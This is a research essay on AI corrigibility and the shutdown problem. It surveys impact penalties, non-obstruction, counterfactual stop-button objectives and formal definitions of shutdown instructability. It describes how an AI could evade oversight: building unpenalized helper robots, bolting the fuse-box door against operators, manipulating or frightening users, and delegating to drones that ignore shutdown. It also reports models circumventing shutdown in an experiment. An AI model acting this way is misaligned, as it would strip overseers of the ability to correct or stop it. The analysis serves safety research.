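Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier devised utility indifference, found the more serious counterexample. In Armstrong (2020), *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, a robot earns a point when a blue button at the end of a long corridor is pressed. Alcoves along the corridor contain pads that permanently give a robot the power to teleport anywhere. The designers don't want the robot to become that powerful, so they add an auxiliary goal, a large reward for standing on a red button that nobody can reach without teleporting.

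Suppose pressing the red button earns a reward of 100 and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. The robot starts two moves from a pad and needs a third to teleport, so its attainable reward is 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9. A step closer to the pad raises this to 81, and a step away lowers it to 65.6. With a heavy penalty on either change, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a pad, and presses the blue button without teleporting, so the penalty seems to work.

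Then Armstrong gives the robot some spare parts.

1. The robot assembles a second robot on a square beside it. The quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the pad itself, so its attainable reward stays at 72.9 and it pays nothing.
2. It programs the helper to pursue the blue button, without giving it the penalty. In Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the program tells the helper to do nothing for its first two turns, so that switching it on does not change what the first robot could achieve by setting off at once.
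3. The first robot activates the helper and does nothing from then on. Doing nothing is the baseline, so the penalty is zero for good, whatever the helper does.
4. The helper steps onto a pad, gains the power to teleport and presses the blue button. The first robot gets its point.

The robot benefits from this plan whenever building the helper is sufficiently quicker than walking. The penalty fails because Q_i describes what the first robot could do if it switched to pursuing R_i, so the helper's powers count only as far as the first robot could use them.

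Adding the helper's abilities to the penalty would require a definition of a helper. Armstrong doubts there is one, since the robot could get the same result by setting a boulder rolling in the right direction. A boulder makes no decisions, so it makes little sense to ask what it could achieve by choosing differently.

This version of the trick completely defeats the single-step penalty. The look-ahead method that passed the off-switch test is harder to get around, because the helper is active during the steps the method covers, so any change it makes to what the first robot could achieve shows up. Armstrong finds that some restrictions on the helper then survive in a weaker form, where a rule against gaining the ability to do something becomes a rule against doing it.

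In one of Armstrong's examples, the robot is eight moves from the red button and gives the helper its only pair of legs. The helper promises to press the button if ordered to, taking exactly eight turns to do so. The first robot's measured ability to get the button pressed is therefore unchanged, and it never gives the order. The helper can do anything that leaves it able to keep this promise. Armstrong compares this to carrying little cash but keeping a bank card. With many auxiliary goals, the helper would have to satisfy many such conditions at once. A capable helper might manage this, and the AI's penalty would only need to be lower than if it did the job itself.

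In his summary tables for *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that helpers undermine attainable utility preservation more than they undermine relative reachability. A helper gets around the limit that attainable utility preservation is meant to put on the AI's power, but not relative reachability's requirement that enough options stay open. But relative reachability failed the off-switch test, so its robustness to helpers does little to make an AI corrigible.

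### Penalizing power over the AI's own goal

Turner agreed that the gap between measured and actual power was the main open problem for impact penalties. Later in February 2020 he proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and using the AI's main goal instead. An AI gathers power in order to serve that goal, he reasoned, so it cannot profit from a trick that holds its ability to serve the goal constant. His new penalty also ignores losses of ability:

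λ × max(E[V(s′) | a] − E[V(s′) | ∅], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V(s) is the most the AI could earn on its main goal from state s, and s′ is the next state. The denominator is what the AI would lose by doing nothing for a step. In the off-switch level, this version disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the earlier single-step version disabled it at values of λ up to 1.

Armstrong soon found a counterexample to this version too, again using a helper that the robot builds. Suppose building it takes ten turns. If the robot finishes on time, the helper holds it back for one turn before starting work, and if the robot finishes a turn late, the helper starts immediately. Continuing and pausing for a turn therefore lead to the same expected reward at each point during construction. The formula measures no gain in power at any step, and once the helper exists, the robot can go back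 to doing nothing.

Other critics thought the new penalty measured the wrong thing. One imagined an AI that earns reward by designing viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escaped and killed most of humanity, the AI would be no better at designing viruses than before, so the formula would not penalize it for the pandemic, though it would penalize it for reading a biology textbook. Another critic asked what it means to make paperclips without becoming better able to make them, and whether an AI under that rule could repair a broken machine or switch to a better steel supplier. The pandemic case seems to me decisive against the formula as a general safeguard, because the formula does not measure harm to people. Turner himself gave only a 65% probability that penalizing an AI's power to achieve its own goal is the better choice for superhuman systems.

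A later proposal includes a version of the original penalty, based on the AI's beliefs, among several ranked safety terms. But all these versions measure the AI's abilities and assume that people's abilities will be preserved as a result. Heitzig and Potham (2026) make this criticism in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* and propose goal-attainment power, which scores the human's abilities directly.

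### Non-obstruction

Turner had moved in that direction himself by the end of 2020. He asked what people want from corrigibility in the first place, and answered that they want an AI that doesn't get in their way, whatever their goals turn out to be. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in S

V_P(on) is the human's expected payoff, measured by goal P, if she turns the AI on and then acts as she would if P were her goal. V_P(off) is the same quantity if she leaves the AI off. The AI's policy is fixed, so only the human's behaviour changes with the goal, through a function Turner calls pol, which takes a goal and returns what she would do to pursue it.

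In his example, the human can get donuts or dogs on her own, but only the AI can make pancakes. The payoffs below are illustrative, and the last column adds an AI that gives her whichever of the three she asks for.

| The human's goal | AI off | AI always makes pancakes | AI does as she asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes, or failing that donuts | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Donuts, or failing that pancakes | 10 | 6 | 10 |
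| Dogs | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The pancake machine obstructs two of the three goals. The obliging AI obstructs none, and it doesn't need a theory of what she really wants because her requests provide that information.

The definition handles some manipulation in the same way. If a person asks an AI for advice on shoes and would end up with blue ones whatever her taste, the AI has obstructed most of the tastes she might have had. Showing this doesn't require a separate definition of manipulation or an inspection of the AI's intentions. Turner thought literal corrigibility was much harder to define. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) later analysed non-obstruction alongside a formal definition of obeying a shutdown instruction.

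However, Turner's examples show that non-obstruction is an unreliable test for corrigibility. An AI would pass if it hid, repaid people for the little energy it used, and destroyed itself once they had built something better, even though nobody could correct it. So would an AI that greatly increased everyone's ability to pursue their goals but refused all modification. Turner accepts these results because he thinks corrigibility matters only for what it lets people achieve. Conversely, an AI that never resisted correction but acted too fast for anyone to correct it in time would be corrigible by his definition and still obstruct people.

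The definition depends only on outcomes, so luck can also affect whether an AI counts as obstructive. A benevolent AI is obstructive if turning it on happens to set off a nuclear bomb through an unlikely chain of events. An AI that kills people is non-obstructive if someone else was about to release a hostile AI that would have killed them anyway. Turner asks readers to interpret "off" sensibly by imagining what people could achieve through their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month. He also warns that several AIs might each be non-obstructive but together push the world in a bad direction.

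### Who chooses the goals, and how the human behaves

A paperclip maximizer is non-obstructive if S contains only the goal of making paperclips. An AI that seizes power and enforces people's present values passes if S contains only those values, but fails if S also includes values they might adopt after further thought. If S contains every goal, no AI passes, because every AI obstructs the goal that nobody should ever turn on an AI. Any irreversible act also puts some goal out of reach. Turner therefore leaves out silly goals and allows a small loss on the rest. He also considers an AI that helps with everything except torture. This AI is non-obstructive only if S excludes torture. Choosing S requires a moral judgement, though a less exacting one than choosing a single goal for the AI to maximize.

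The assumptions about the human matter as much. Turner notes that a paperclip maximizer might not obstruct people who were far more intelligent than it was. Suppose an AI rearranges the economy so that, for any goal, a flawless planner's score rises from 10 to 12 while an ordinary person's falls from 6 to 1. If pol describes the flawless planner, the AI passes. One critic objected that an AI judged against an unrealistically competent human could leave real people in a position where small mistakes are disastrous, then blame them for making those mistakes.

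Assuming realistic, fallible humans leads to a different problem. Suppose people have one of two goals, P or Q, but can't yet tell which. Left alone, they would follow a plan worth 100 for Q and 40 for P. The AI knows of another plan, worth 99 for Q and 90 for P, which people would adopt if they heard about it. Telling them lowers V_Q(on) from 100 to 99, so a strictly non-obstructive AI has to keep quiet. It must preserve whatever people would have achieved for Q by mistake, even if most of them would gladly give up a little of it. In the discussion, Turner suggested requiring the AI to preserve only, say, 98% of what people could achieve without it for each goal, and the critic agreed that this would resolve the likely cases. With that margin the AI could tell people about the better plan, but it would have to stay silent if that plan were worth 97 for Q. Neither of them had a way to calculate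 how large the margin should be.

Turner answered more broadly that he meant non-obstruction as a way of thinking about what corrigibility is for, and had never proposed it as a constraint for an AI to optimize under. He did not expect anyone to be able to compute pol. He also thought that real people would be reasonably good at pursuing the goals that matter. If they were not, he argued, an AI that let them correct it would not bring about good outcomes either.

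## Scores that plan for what the human might have wanted

Turner's non-obstruction test depends on how things would go if the human had a different goal, which is hard to calculate for every goal she might have. A smaller version varies only whether she wants to stop the AI, and is simple enough to write into the AI's objective.

The tool for this is causal intervention, which means setting a variable in a model to a chosen value and ignoring whatever normally causes it, while its effects follow as usual. For example, a falling barometer needle is evidence of a storm, but not if someone pushed it down by hand. The notation do(needle = low) represents that push.

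This difference removes the incentive that utility indifference gives an AI to build an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. Under do(no press), the AI plans as if the button will stay up whatever the arm does. The coin is still equally likely to land heads or tails, so building the arm is worth 5, no more than watching the toss.

### Fixing the button

Jessica Taylor, in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, examined an objective of roughly this form, where q is a weight between 0 and 1:

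U = q × E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press)]

She pictured the interventions as rare accidents in which a hidden mechanism holds the button up or forces it down, and the AI cares only about those occasions. Physical force on the button makes no difference on those occasions, so the AI has no reason to press it or to keep people away from it. Before the moment of decision, the AI gathers resources and puts off important choices. Afterwards, it follows whichever utility function the button indicates. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a short post that reinvented the scheme, adds that such an AI makes no serious effort to press its button but won't avoid standing on it either.

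The AI can go wrong because it plans for one state of the button while predicting another. Suppose it sees a 90% chance that its operators will try to press the button at noon. If the button fails, they will cut the power. The AI makes 100 paperclips if it keeps running and none if it stops. It can bolt the door to the fuse box, but doing so means making five fewer paperclips.

| First action | Paperclips if the button is held up | Paperclips the AI really predicts |
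|---|---|---|
| Leave the door alone | 10 | **10** |
| Bolt the door | **95** | 9.5 |

The AI predicts that the button will almost certainly work, so it expects bolting the door to be a small waste. But half of its objective concerns a world where the button stays up, and in that world the operators try to cut the power at the fuse box nine times out of ten. The other half, where the button goes down, doesn't depend on the door, so the AI bolts it. The bolt matters only if the button really fails, and then it blocks the operators' last resort, cutting the power. In Taylor's version, the humans resort to bombs and the AI manipulates them psychologically to prevent this. She thought telling people not to resist after a failed press would be brittle and unrealistic.

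The same mismatch makes the AI easy to exploit. Suppose a stranger offers it a bet that wins one paperclip if the button stays up at noon and loses ten if it goes down. In the world where the AI counts paperclips, it is certain to win one, so it accepts, even though by its own predictions it loses 8.9 on average. Taylor suspected that a good solution would have to avoid the intervention, but didn't know whether such a solution existed.

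### Fixing the wish

tailcalled, who soon afterwards objected to Turner's bit-counting formula, moved the intervention from the button to the person. The proposal, *Stop button* (2021), uses the objective

U = B_s + V_f

B is high if the button goes down and the AI shuts down soon after, say within a minute. V is whatever utility function the AI had before, however unsafe. The subscript s means "if a human tries to press the button", and f means "if no human does". The AI calculates the two terms by running its model of the world twice. The model must contain a variable W for whether a human wants to press the button. The AI keeps resetting W to yes in one run and to no in the other, whatever the model would otherwise predict.

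In the three-step game, suppose again that the AI can make 100 paperclips, or five fewer if it tampers. Shutting down when someone wants it to is worth 10.

| First action | B_s | V_f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 | **110** |
| Talk people out of pressing | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Provoke people into pressing | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Disconnect the button | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Press the button itself | 10 | 0 | 10 |

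Persuading or provoking the human would only waste effort, because the AI calculates each term with the human's wish already fixed. Disconnecting the button would lose all of B_s, so this AI, unlike Taylor's, has a reason to keep the button working. If someone presses it, the AI treats the press as evidence that it is in the "should stop" case and shuts down. It also has less reason to bolt the fuse-box door, since it makes its paperclips in a world where nobody is trying to stop it.

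In this table, leaving the button alone wins for any positive shutdown reward, but the tuning problem of 2015 returns if something other than a person might press the button. If there is a 20% chance that a falling rock presses it, V_f drops to 80 and the total to 90, so the AI does better by disconnecting the button, which scores 95. The designers would need a shutdown reward above 15 to prevent this. tailcalled expected such accidents to be rare but, when a commenter raised premature shutdowns, agreed that the two utilities have to be in balance with the costs of the two kinds of error.

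The post concedes several other difficulties. A person on the way to the button might trip and die, so an AI that maximizes B_s will watch people closely for any desire to stop it and press the button for them if it finds one. Dead people can't reveal such a desire, which gives the AI a reason to keep people alive, possibly in conditions worse than death. The formula also leaves open whose wish counts. Read literally, "no human" lets the AI work only while all of humanity agrees to it. And because the AI never reasons that bad behaviour might get it stopped, the button does nothing to make it behave well, and any wish to please people has to come from V.

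Delegation is the most serious gap. In one of tailcalled's scenarios, people press the button and the AI stops, but its drones carry on and kill everyone, and both terms are still high. Utility indifference fails the same way in the construction machinery example, because B covers only the AI's own shutdown, not what it has set in motion. The AI also has a mild incentive to delegate, since falling rocks can't stop drones that ignore the button. tailcalled suggested subtracting a measure of the AI's impact, calculated as if someone had pressed the button, but had not thought this through.

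### When people react to the AI

Nate Soares, the first author of the 2015 paper, raised a different objection in the comments on *Stop button*. He imagined an AI that locks its doors when people want to stop it, because their wish has ordinary causes and the AI cares only about wishes set by intervention. tailcalled replied that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so an AI facing people who really want to stop it should act just as it would if that wish had been set by intervention.

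tailcalled's argument rested on a plan to train the AI in simulations where the designers override people's wishes, rewarding B in the runs where people try to stop the AI and V in the rest. Soares doubted that an AI's motives would follow its training so closely, and asked for an account of what the AI itself would believe and want. tailcalled answered that it starts each run without knowing which kind it is in, and Soares pointed out a cheap way to find out. It can scare the humans at once. If they go for the button, it shuts down, and if they stay calm, it knows that nobody will ever press the button and can pursue V freely.

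tailcalled answered that the simulated people should sometimes start calm and turn against the AI later, so early calm would prove nothing. Soares replied that an AI expecting such a switch might ignore attempts to stop it in the first few days, because they could date from before the switch. tailcalled then counted any run with an attempt at any point as a stopping run. Soares thought the AI would still scare people, to bring their wishes into the open sooner. In tailcalled's view, frightened people might hide their wishes, and an easily reached button would reveal them faster, but tailcalled did not rule out some manipulation of this sort.

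Soares came to think the proposal contained a good idea. An AI that acts as though people's desire to shut it down is independent of its behaviour has no reason to deceive them about its goals. But he still doubted that training could instil this assumption, because it is false. Outside the simulations, people react to what the AI does, and a capable AI would notice that.

For a stop button, tailcalled thought this might not matter, because the AI shuts down at the first sign that someone wants it to, before it has seen much evidence of people reacting. But in a follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled conceded that the approach fails when the AI has to keep responding to people.

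The example is an AI that orders food for a meetup. In each training run, the designers secretly choose a food, make the simulated guests say at random moments that they want it, and reward the AI if the guests get it. The AI learns to treat what guests say as evidence about the secret food, so it listens to them and has no reason to talk them into anything. But real guests object right after the AI suggests something they find unethical. Once the AI concludes that its suggestions cause the objections, it stops treating the objections as evidence about the secret food and has no reason left to respect them.

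Training barely discourages an AI from listening to the first five objections and ignoring the rest. Suppose a simulated objection follows a suggestion by pure chance one time in ten. Five such coincidences in a row have a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the AI loses almost nothing in training by ignoring later objections. At a real meetup, it then stops listening after the fifth. tailcalled drew the general lesson that what actually happens must not look like an astronomical coincidence under the training distribution.

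tailcalled considered three repairs and trusted none of them. Scoring the AI on its worst case would make it prepare for extreme and unhelpful situations. Making the simulated reactions more realistic means letting the AI's behaviour influence them, which restores the incentive to manipulate. The last idea was to combine realistic reactions with myopia, so that the AI ignores its own influence on them, but tailcalled found myopic optimization too unpredictable to prove much about. Harms later turned to an extra counterfactual too, when he tried to repair his own formula.

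### Two subagents that must agree

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, went back to fixing the button, and replaced the single sum with a negotiation. Their AI contains two subagents, each an expected-utility maximizer:

Working subagent: maximize E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations]

Shutdown subagent: maximize E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations]

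Here u₁ rewards normal work and u₂ rewards shutting down. Either subagent can veto an action, in which case the AI takes a default action. Wentworth and Lorell assume the subagents can make binding contracts.

The subagents first agree that control of the AI will depend on the button. The working subagent is planning for a world where the button stays up, so it promises the shutdown subagent full control if the button goes down. In return, the shutdown subagent promises it full control if the button stays up. Once the AI sees the button, one subagent takes over completely, and the AI either works or shuts down.

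Before that, the veto protects the option of shutting down. In the example of the AI that could build construction machinery with or without a halt command, the working subagent prefers machines that never halt, because they save a short delay. The shutdown subagent plans for the button being pressed, after which those machines would keep running, so it vetoes them if they leave it worse off than the default. This addresses the problem that looked hardest in 2015, provided that u₂ takes into account what the machines do.

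One critic thought the subagents could still agree to manipulate the button. Suppose a press, no press, and a lottery win that gives the AI control of the button are equally likely. The win is worth 6 to the working subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent, and the other outcomes are worth 0 to both. If the AI keeps the button up after a win rather than pressing it, the working subagent's average over the unpressed cases rises from 0 to 3. The shutdown subagent's average over the pressed cases also rises, from −3 to 0, because the win is no longer one of those cases, so both would agree to this. Wentworth and Lorell replied that this calculation conditions on the state of the button, as utility indifference did. Under an intervention, neither subagent expects to control the button at all, and the critic accepted the point.

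Neither subagent looks after the button or the people who use it. Wentworth and Lorell agreed, when asked, that the shutdown subagent would not veto removing the button. They hope the working subagent won't bother to remove it, since it expects no press. They also accept in their post that the AI doesn't particularly care if its actions happen to kill the operators. The lottery critic added that both subagents' plans depend entirely on reading the button correctly, so they would want it in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors and without any humans, who might cut the wires or block the camera.

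Another critic asked about the signal that carries the button's state to the AI. Wentworth and Lorell answered that both subagents want it to be accurate, because each plans on the true state being in its favour. Their answer holds if the intervention fixes the button, but it doesn't cover the critic's other case, in which the intervention fixes the signal itself. The subagents would then expect the right signal to arrive with or without a receiver, and might leave the receiver out of any copy they built. The AI has a reason to maintain only what lies between the fixed variable and its own decision. This favours tailcalled's choice of the wish as the variable to fix, though that requires finding a wish in the AI's model of the world.

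Taylor pointed out in the comments that the bad bets she had identified also occur here. Wentworth and Lorell expected corrigible agents to be inefficient in some ways, but hoped to avoid this one. They suggested adding a subagent that uses the AI's real predictions and cares only about winning bets inside the AI, though they did not know whether it would bring back an incentive to influence the button. A commenter objected more broadly that a solution to the shutdown problem should not make the AI act on false beliefs at all.

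The vetoes also cause problems. If the default action is to do nothing, the shutdown subagent may accept that and veto everything, so u₂ must somehow favour certain actions over idleness. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to give the working subagent most of the bargaining power, but a critic asked what that could mean when either subagent can threaten to veto everything unless it gets an equal share. Another critic worried about investments that lose 1 point now and gain 10 in every later step, because a subagent certain of shutdown in the second step would count only the loss. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the shutdown subagent has a different utility function, so an action that lowers u₁ need not lower u₂.

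Wentworth and Lorell let people press the button at any time by adding a subagent for each moment at which the first press could come, and one for the case where it never does. They hoped to handle richer instructions in the same way, with a subagent for every possible sequence. One commenter objected that the number of subagents then grows exponentially. Ten separate yes-or-no instructions require 1,024 subagents. If each has an independent 1% chance of vetoing a plan, the plan passes about once in 30,000 attempts. The commenter still thought the design plausibly solves the shutdown problem itself.

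## Causal definitions of obeying a shutdown instruction

Taylor, tailcalled, and Wentworth and Lorell put causal interventions inside the AI's objective, but Carey and Everitt use interventions to define the behaviour that a good objective should produce. Their definition concerns what an AI does when it deals with a particular human, so it applies to any AI, including one that doesn't maximize a utility function.

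Their model is a chain of five variables:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the AI does before the human decides whether to stop it. H is her request, which is 0 if she asks for shutdown and 1 if she lets the AI continue. D₂ is the AI's response. S is 0 if the AI really shuts down, and U is how good the result is for her, with 0 as neutral.

D₂ and S are separate because an AI can decide to stop but fail to do so. S is 0 only if the AI and all its subagents have stopped. If an AI switches itself off but leaves behind subagents that ignore the instruction, S is still 1.

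The running example is a chatbot that tries to keep people talking. Half of its users gain 1 if the conversation continues, and the other half lose 1. Shutdown is worth 0 to everyone. The chatbot can manipulate a user, which makes her ask for whichever option is worse for her. It can then follow her request or do the opposite of it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Let x be everything the human has to go on when she makes her request, and let U_off be the utility she would get if an intervention shut the AI down at that point. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

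- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human asks for shutdown, the AI shuts down. The intervention do(H = 0) extends this to situations in which she would not in fact have asked.
- Vigilance: with probability 1, if E[U | x] < E[U_off | x], then H = 0. Whenever she can expect shutdown to be better for her than what the AI is going to do, she asks for it.
- Caution: E[U_off] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the AI down does not leave her below the neutral level.

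All four of the chatbot's policies are cautious, but only one is also obedient and keeps the user vigilant. The last column covers shutdown alignment, a weaker property introduced later.

| Policy | Average value to the user | Obedient | User vigilant | Shutdown aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone and obey | **0.5** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate her and obey | −0.5 | Yes | No | No |
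| Leave her alone and do the reverse | −0.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Manipulate her and do the reverse | **0.5** | No | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, a manipulated user counts as vigilant because vigilance depends on what the AI will actually do. She would be better off without the chatbot but asks it to continue. It stops anyway, so her mistake doesn't harm her.

The caution condition is meant to prevent an AI from making itself indispensable. Suppose an AI takes over a hospital's power supply. The hospital's utility is −5 if the AI stays on and −20 if it is shut down. A vigilant manager leaves it on, and the AI would obey her if she asked it to stop, but the hospital is still worse off than it would have been without the AI. The AI fails the caution test because U_off is −20.

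Together, the conditions guarantee that the AI does not harm the human on average. In any situation where continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient AI shuts down. In every other situation, the human does at least as well as under shutdown. Averaging over all situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_off], and caution ensures that E[U_off] ≥ 0. Vigilance and obedience also ensure that the AI shuts down whenever it should.

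The guarantee allows some bad behaviour. Carey and Everitt describe a cautious AI as one that can "always" be shut down without loss, but their formula only constrains the average. Suppose the outcome of shutdown is worth −10 to the hospital on half of all days and 10 on the rest, because the AI has already done something useful. The average is 0, so the AI is cautious. On the bad days, it can keep running with an outcome worth −9, and a vigilant manager will leave it on because shutdown would be worse.

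The definition also permits manipulation unrelated to shutdown, as long as the AI does enough good to make up for it. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an AI cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The definition even permits manipulating people into vigilance. A human who always asks for shutdown is vigilant by definition, so a chatbot that frightens every user into switching it off satisfies the definition, provided the fright does no net harm. The 2015 desiderata rule out any incentive to do this.

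### Shutting down without being asked

Vigilance requires constant supervision, which is often impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore define a second property, shutdown alignment, which leaves out the human's request:

if E[U | x] < E[U_off | x], then P(S = 0 | x) = 1

An AI that is certain to shut down in some situation leaves the human exactly as well off there as shutdown would. The definition therefore amounts to requiring that the AI never leave the human worse off, in expectation, than shutting down would. Together with caution, this again guarantees that the AI does no harm on average. Every shutdown instructable policy is also shutdown aligned.

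The converse is false. The chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask is shutdown aligned, because it works out their real interests from their distorted requests. The users get a good result but have no control over the chatbot.

Carey and Everitt prove that this gap nearly closes under four conditions: the AI does not shut down every time, its own decision determines whether it shuts down, it is cautious, and it remains uncertain enough about the human's values. Such an AI can be shutdown aligned only by keeping the human vigilant and following her orders. Even then, it is certain to obey only orders that actually occur, a property they call weak shutdown instructability. The result does not apply to the manipulative chatbot, which fails the uncertainty condition because it knows what is good for the user once it has heard the request.

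### When the human changes her mind

Turner's non-obstruction test compares turning an AI on with leaving it off, for each goal the human might have. Carey and Everitt express this test in their model by replacing the human's utility function and the way she decides what to request, then checking that the AI still does at least as well for her as shutdown would.

Suppose a chatbot user comes to care only about whether the chatbot obeys. She gains 1 if it does what she asks and loses 1 if it doesn't. The manipulative chatbot always does the opposite of what she asks, so she always gets −1. If it always shut down instead, it would match her request half the time and she would average 0. The chatbot therefore obstructs her, even though it is shutdown aligned.

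In a comment on Turner's proposal, Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way for an AI to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt partly confirm this by proving that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. Their proof shows that no positive rate of disobedience is safe for every set of values a person might have. For example, if an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of disobeying, someone who would lose 10 million from being disobeyed has an average loss of 10.

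The theorem covers only changes that preserve the user's vigilance. A user who benefits from the chatbot in every situation is vigilant whatever she asks for. If her values change so that the chatbot harms her, and she doesn't notice, the theorem doesn't apply. It therefore protects her control over the AI only while she still recognizes when to use that control.

Non-obstruction in this form also doesn't require caution, because it compares the outcome with what would happen if the AI were shut down after its first action. The hospital AI passes because a loss of 5 is better than a loss of 20. It would fail Turner's original test, because the hospital would have lost nothing if nobody had turned the AI on.

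### Three earlier algorithms and a new one

Carey and Everitt then examine which objectives lead an AI to meet their definition. Utility indifference, the 2015 compensation scheme, produces a weakly shutdown instructable policy under four assumptions. Indifference must leave the human vigilant, the AI must still be able to shut down no matter what it did earlier, both requests must always be possible, and shutdown must do no harm on average. The second assumption excludes the scheme's known weakness, subagents that ignore the shutdown instruction.

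Taylor's objective is the sum of two terms, one computed with the shutdown button fixed as pressed and the other with it fixed as not pressed. Carey and Everitt call it causal indifference, and their shutdown term gives a large penalty if anything is still running. Obedience requires less here, only that some obedient policy exists, because this AI does prepare for shutdown. If the human also stays vigilant and the AI cautious under this objective, the AI is fully shutdown instructable.

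Both schemes thus assume that an AI with no motive to influence the request will leave the human able to make the right one. Carey and Everitt's counterexample is an AI that earns a little extra in normal operation by manipulating people. A chatbot that flatters users to prolong conversations would be one example. Suppose the chatbot is worth 1 to the half of users who benefit from it and −3 to the others, and that flattery stops half of the others from asking for shutdown. The average is ½ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = −¼, which is worse than shutdown. (The formulas they print for this example don't give their stated result of −¼, but these payoffs do.) The chatbot obeys every order and isn't trying to influence whether users ask for shutdown, but flattering them to prolong conversations has that side effect. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, makes a similar point about recommender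 systems, which can change people's preferences without aiming to if the persuasive videos are also the ones people like to click on.

The third method is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. An AI in this framework is shutdown aligned if it can infer the human's values from its observations, controls its own shutdown, knows everything the human knew when she requested shutdown, and never receives an unnecessary shutdown request.

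To see how this can fail, suppose an operator is equally likely to want shutdown, task A or task B. The right task is worth 1, the wrong one −1 and shutdown 0. Manipulating her gives her a small benefit but shifts her answer one place along the list, so that she says "A" when she wants shutdown, "B" when she wants A, and "shutdown" when she wants B. An AI that knows this can manipulate her, reverse the shift and average slightly more than ⅔. If the AI believes this but manipulation actually shifts her answer by two places, its correction always picks the wrong option and it averages about −⅔. An AI that follows her instruction without manipulating her averages ⅔ in either case. The failure resembles the sign error in Carey's earlier work, except that here the AI is wrong about how the human reacts, not about what she wants.

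In Carey and Everitt's own algorithm, constrained optimization, the AI maximizes an arbitrary reward R among the policies that are obedient and cautious and that ensure vigilance. If such a policy exists, the chosen policy is shutdown instructable by definition.

### What the AI must know

The new algorithm has no counterexample of the earlier kind because it takes the definition as its input. That input is difficult to supply because vigilance and caution both depend on U, the human's true utility function. To check vigilance, the AI also has to predict, for every policy it considers, what the human would know and what she would then request.

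Carey and Everitt acknowledge the problem. Designers who had U could build an AI that maximizes it, and people want corrigibility largely because they expect to get U wrong. An error in U would not affect obedience, because the formula for obedience doesn't contain U. But suppose the designers wrongly define U as if everyone enjoys long conversations. A user who keeps talking while being harmed would then still count as vigilant. The AI would obey if she told it to stop, but it could make sure that she never does.

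They hope other methods can approximate the two conditions, the human's vigilance and the AI's caution. Having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or using interpretability tools to detect lies, might help keep her vigilant. Attainable utility preservation, Turner's penalty on changes in the AI's abilities, might make the AI cautious without knowledge of her exact values. None of these methods is likely to ensure vigilance with probability 1, and nobody has worked out how close the approximation must be. Even obedience requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power may be dangerous if the AI runs an electricity network, and useless if it has handed its work to other systems.

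Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that this approach assumes access to an explicit human utility baseline, "limiting practical deployability", and leaves open how to specify a good reward function. The objection is strong against constrained optimization but weaker against the definition, which Nayebi also uses. To show that his own design benefits people on average, he assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless on average, then applies Carey and Everitt's theorem. His AI doesn't have to calculate whether the human is vigilant, but the guarantee of benefit still depends on her vigilance.

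### Obedience relative to circumstances

Carey and Everitt require an AI to obey every shutdown order. Thorstad relaxes this requirement by restating the shutdown problem for a chosen set of circumstances C. The AI must shut down on request in C, must not try to prevent requests in C, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Any kind of request counts, not only the press of a button. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because it may be good for an AI to encourage people to stop it before it causes a catastrophe.

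He is mainly interested in whether the difficulty of shutting AI down supports arguments about existential risk. He therefore chooses as C the circumstances in which the AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. This changes which behaviours count as failures:

| Behaviour | Thornley's 2024 requirements | Shutdown instructability | Thorstad's catastrophic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a shutdown order during a harmless task | Fails | Fails | Passes |
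| Warns people that it is about to cause a catastrophe, so that they stop it | Fails | Can pass | Passes |
| Frightens contented users into shutting it down | Fails | Can pass | Passes if this serves its goals |
| Talks people out of stopping a catastrophe | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The first row describes real systems. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Three of the 13 models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad does not think this shows much about catastrophes, since the task was harmless and another team's follow-up removed the behaviour by giving clearer instructions.

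The third row is a drawback of dropping the ban altogether. In the 2015 game, an AI with too large a reward for shutdown might do harm to get someone to press the button. It would not resist any request, so it could meet all of Thorstad's conditions. His reason for dropping the ban justifies honest warnings about a catastrophe but not provocation, so an exception for such warnings would have been enough.

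Thorstad also thinks the request itself should change what we expect of the AI. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button and cares only about what follows. Thorstad compares the AI to his dog, who prefers to eat whatever he finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to stop could convince an AI that continuing is dangerous, or the AI might simply care about respecting such requests. The first possibility relies on the same reasoning as the off-switch game, and it also fails if the AI is already certain that its plan is good. The second assumes that training has already given the AI some respect for what people want.

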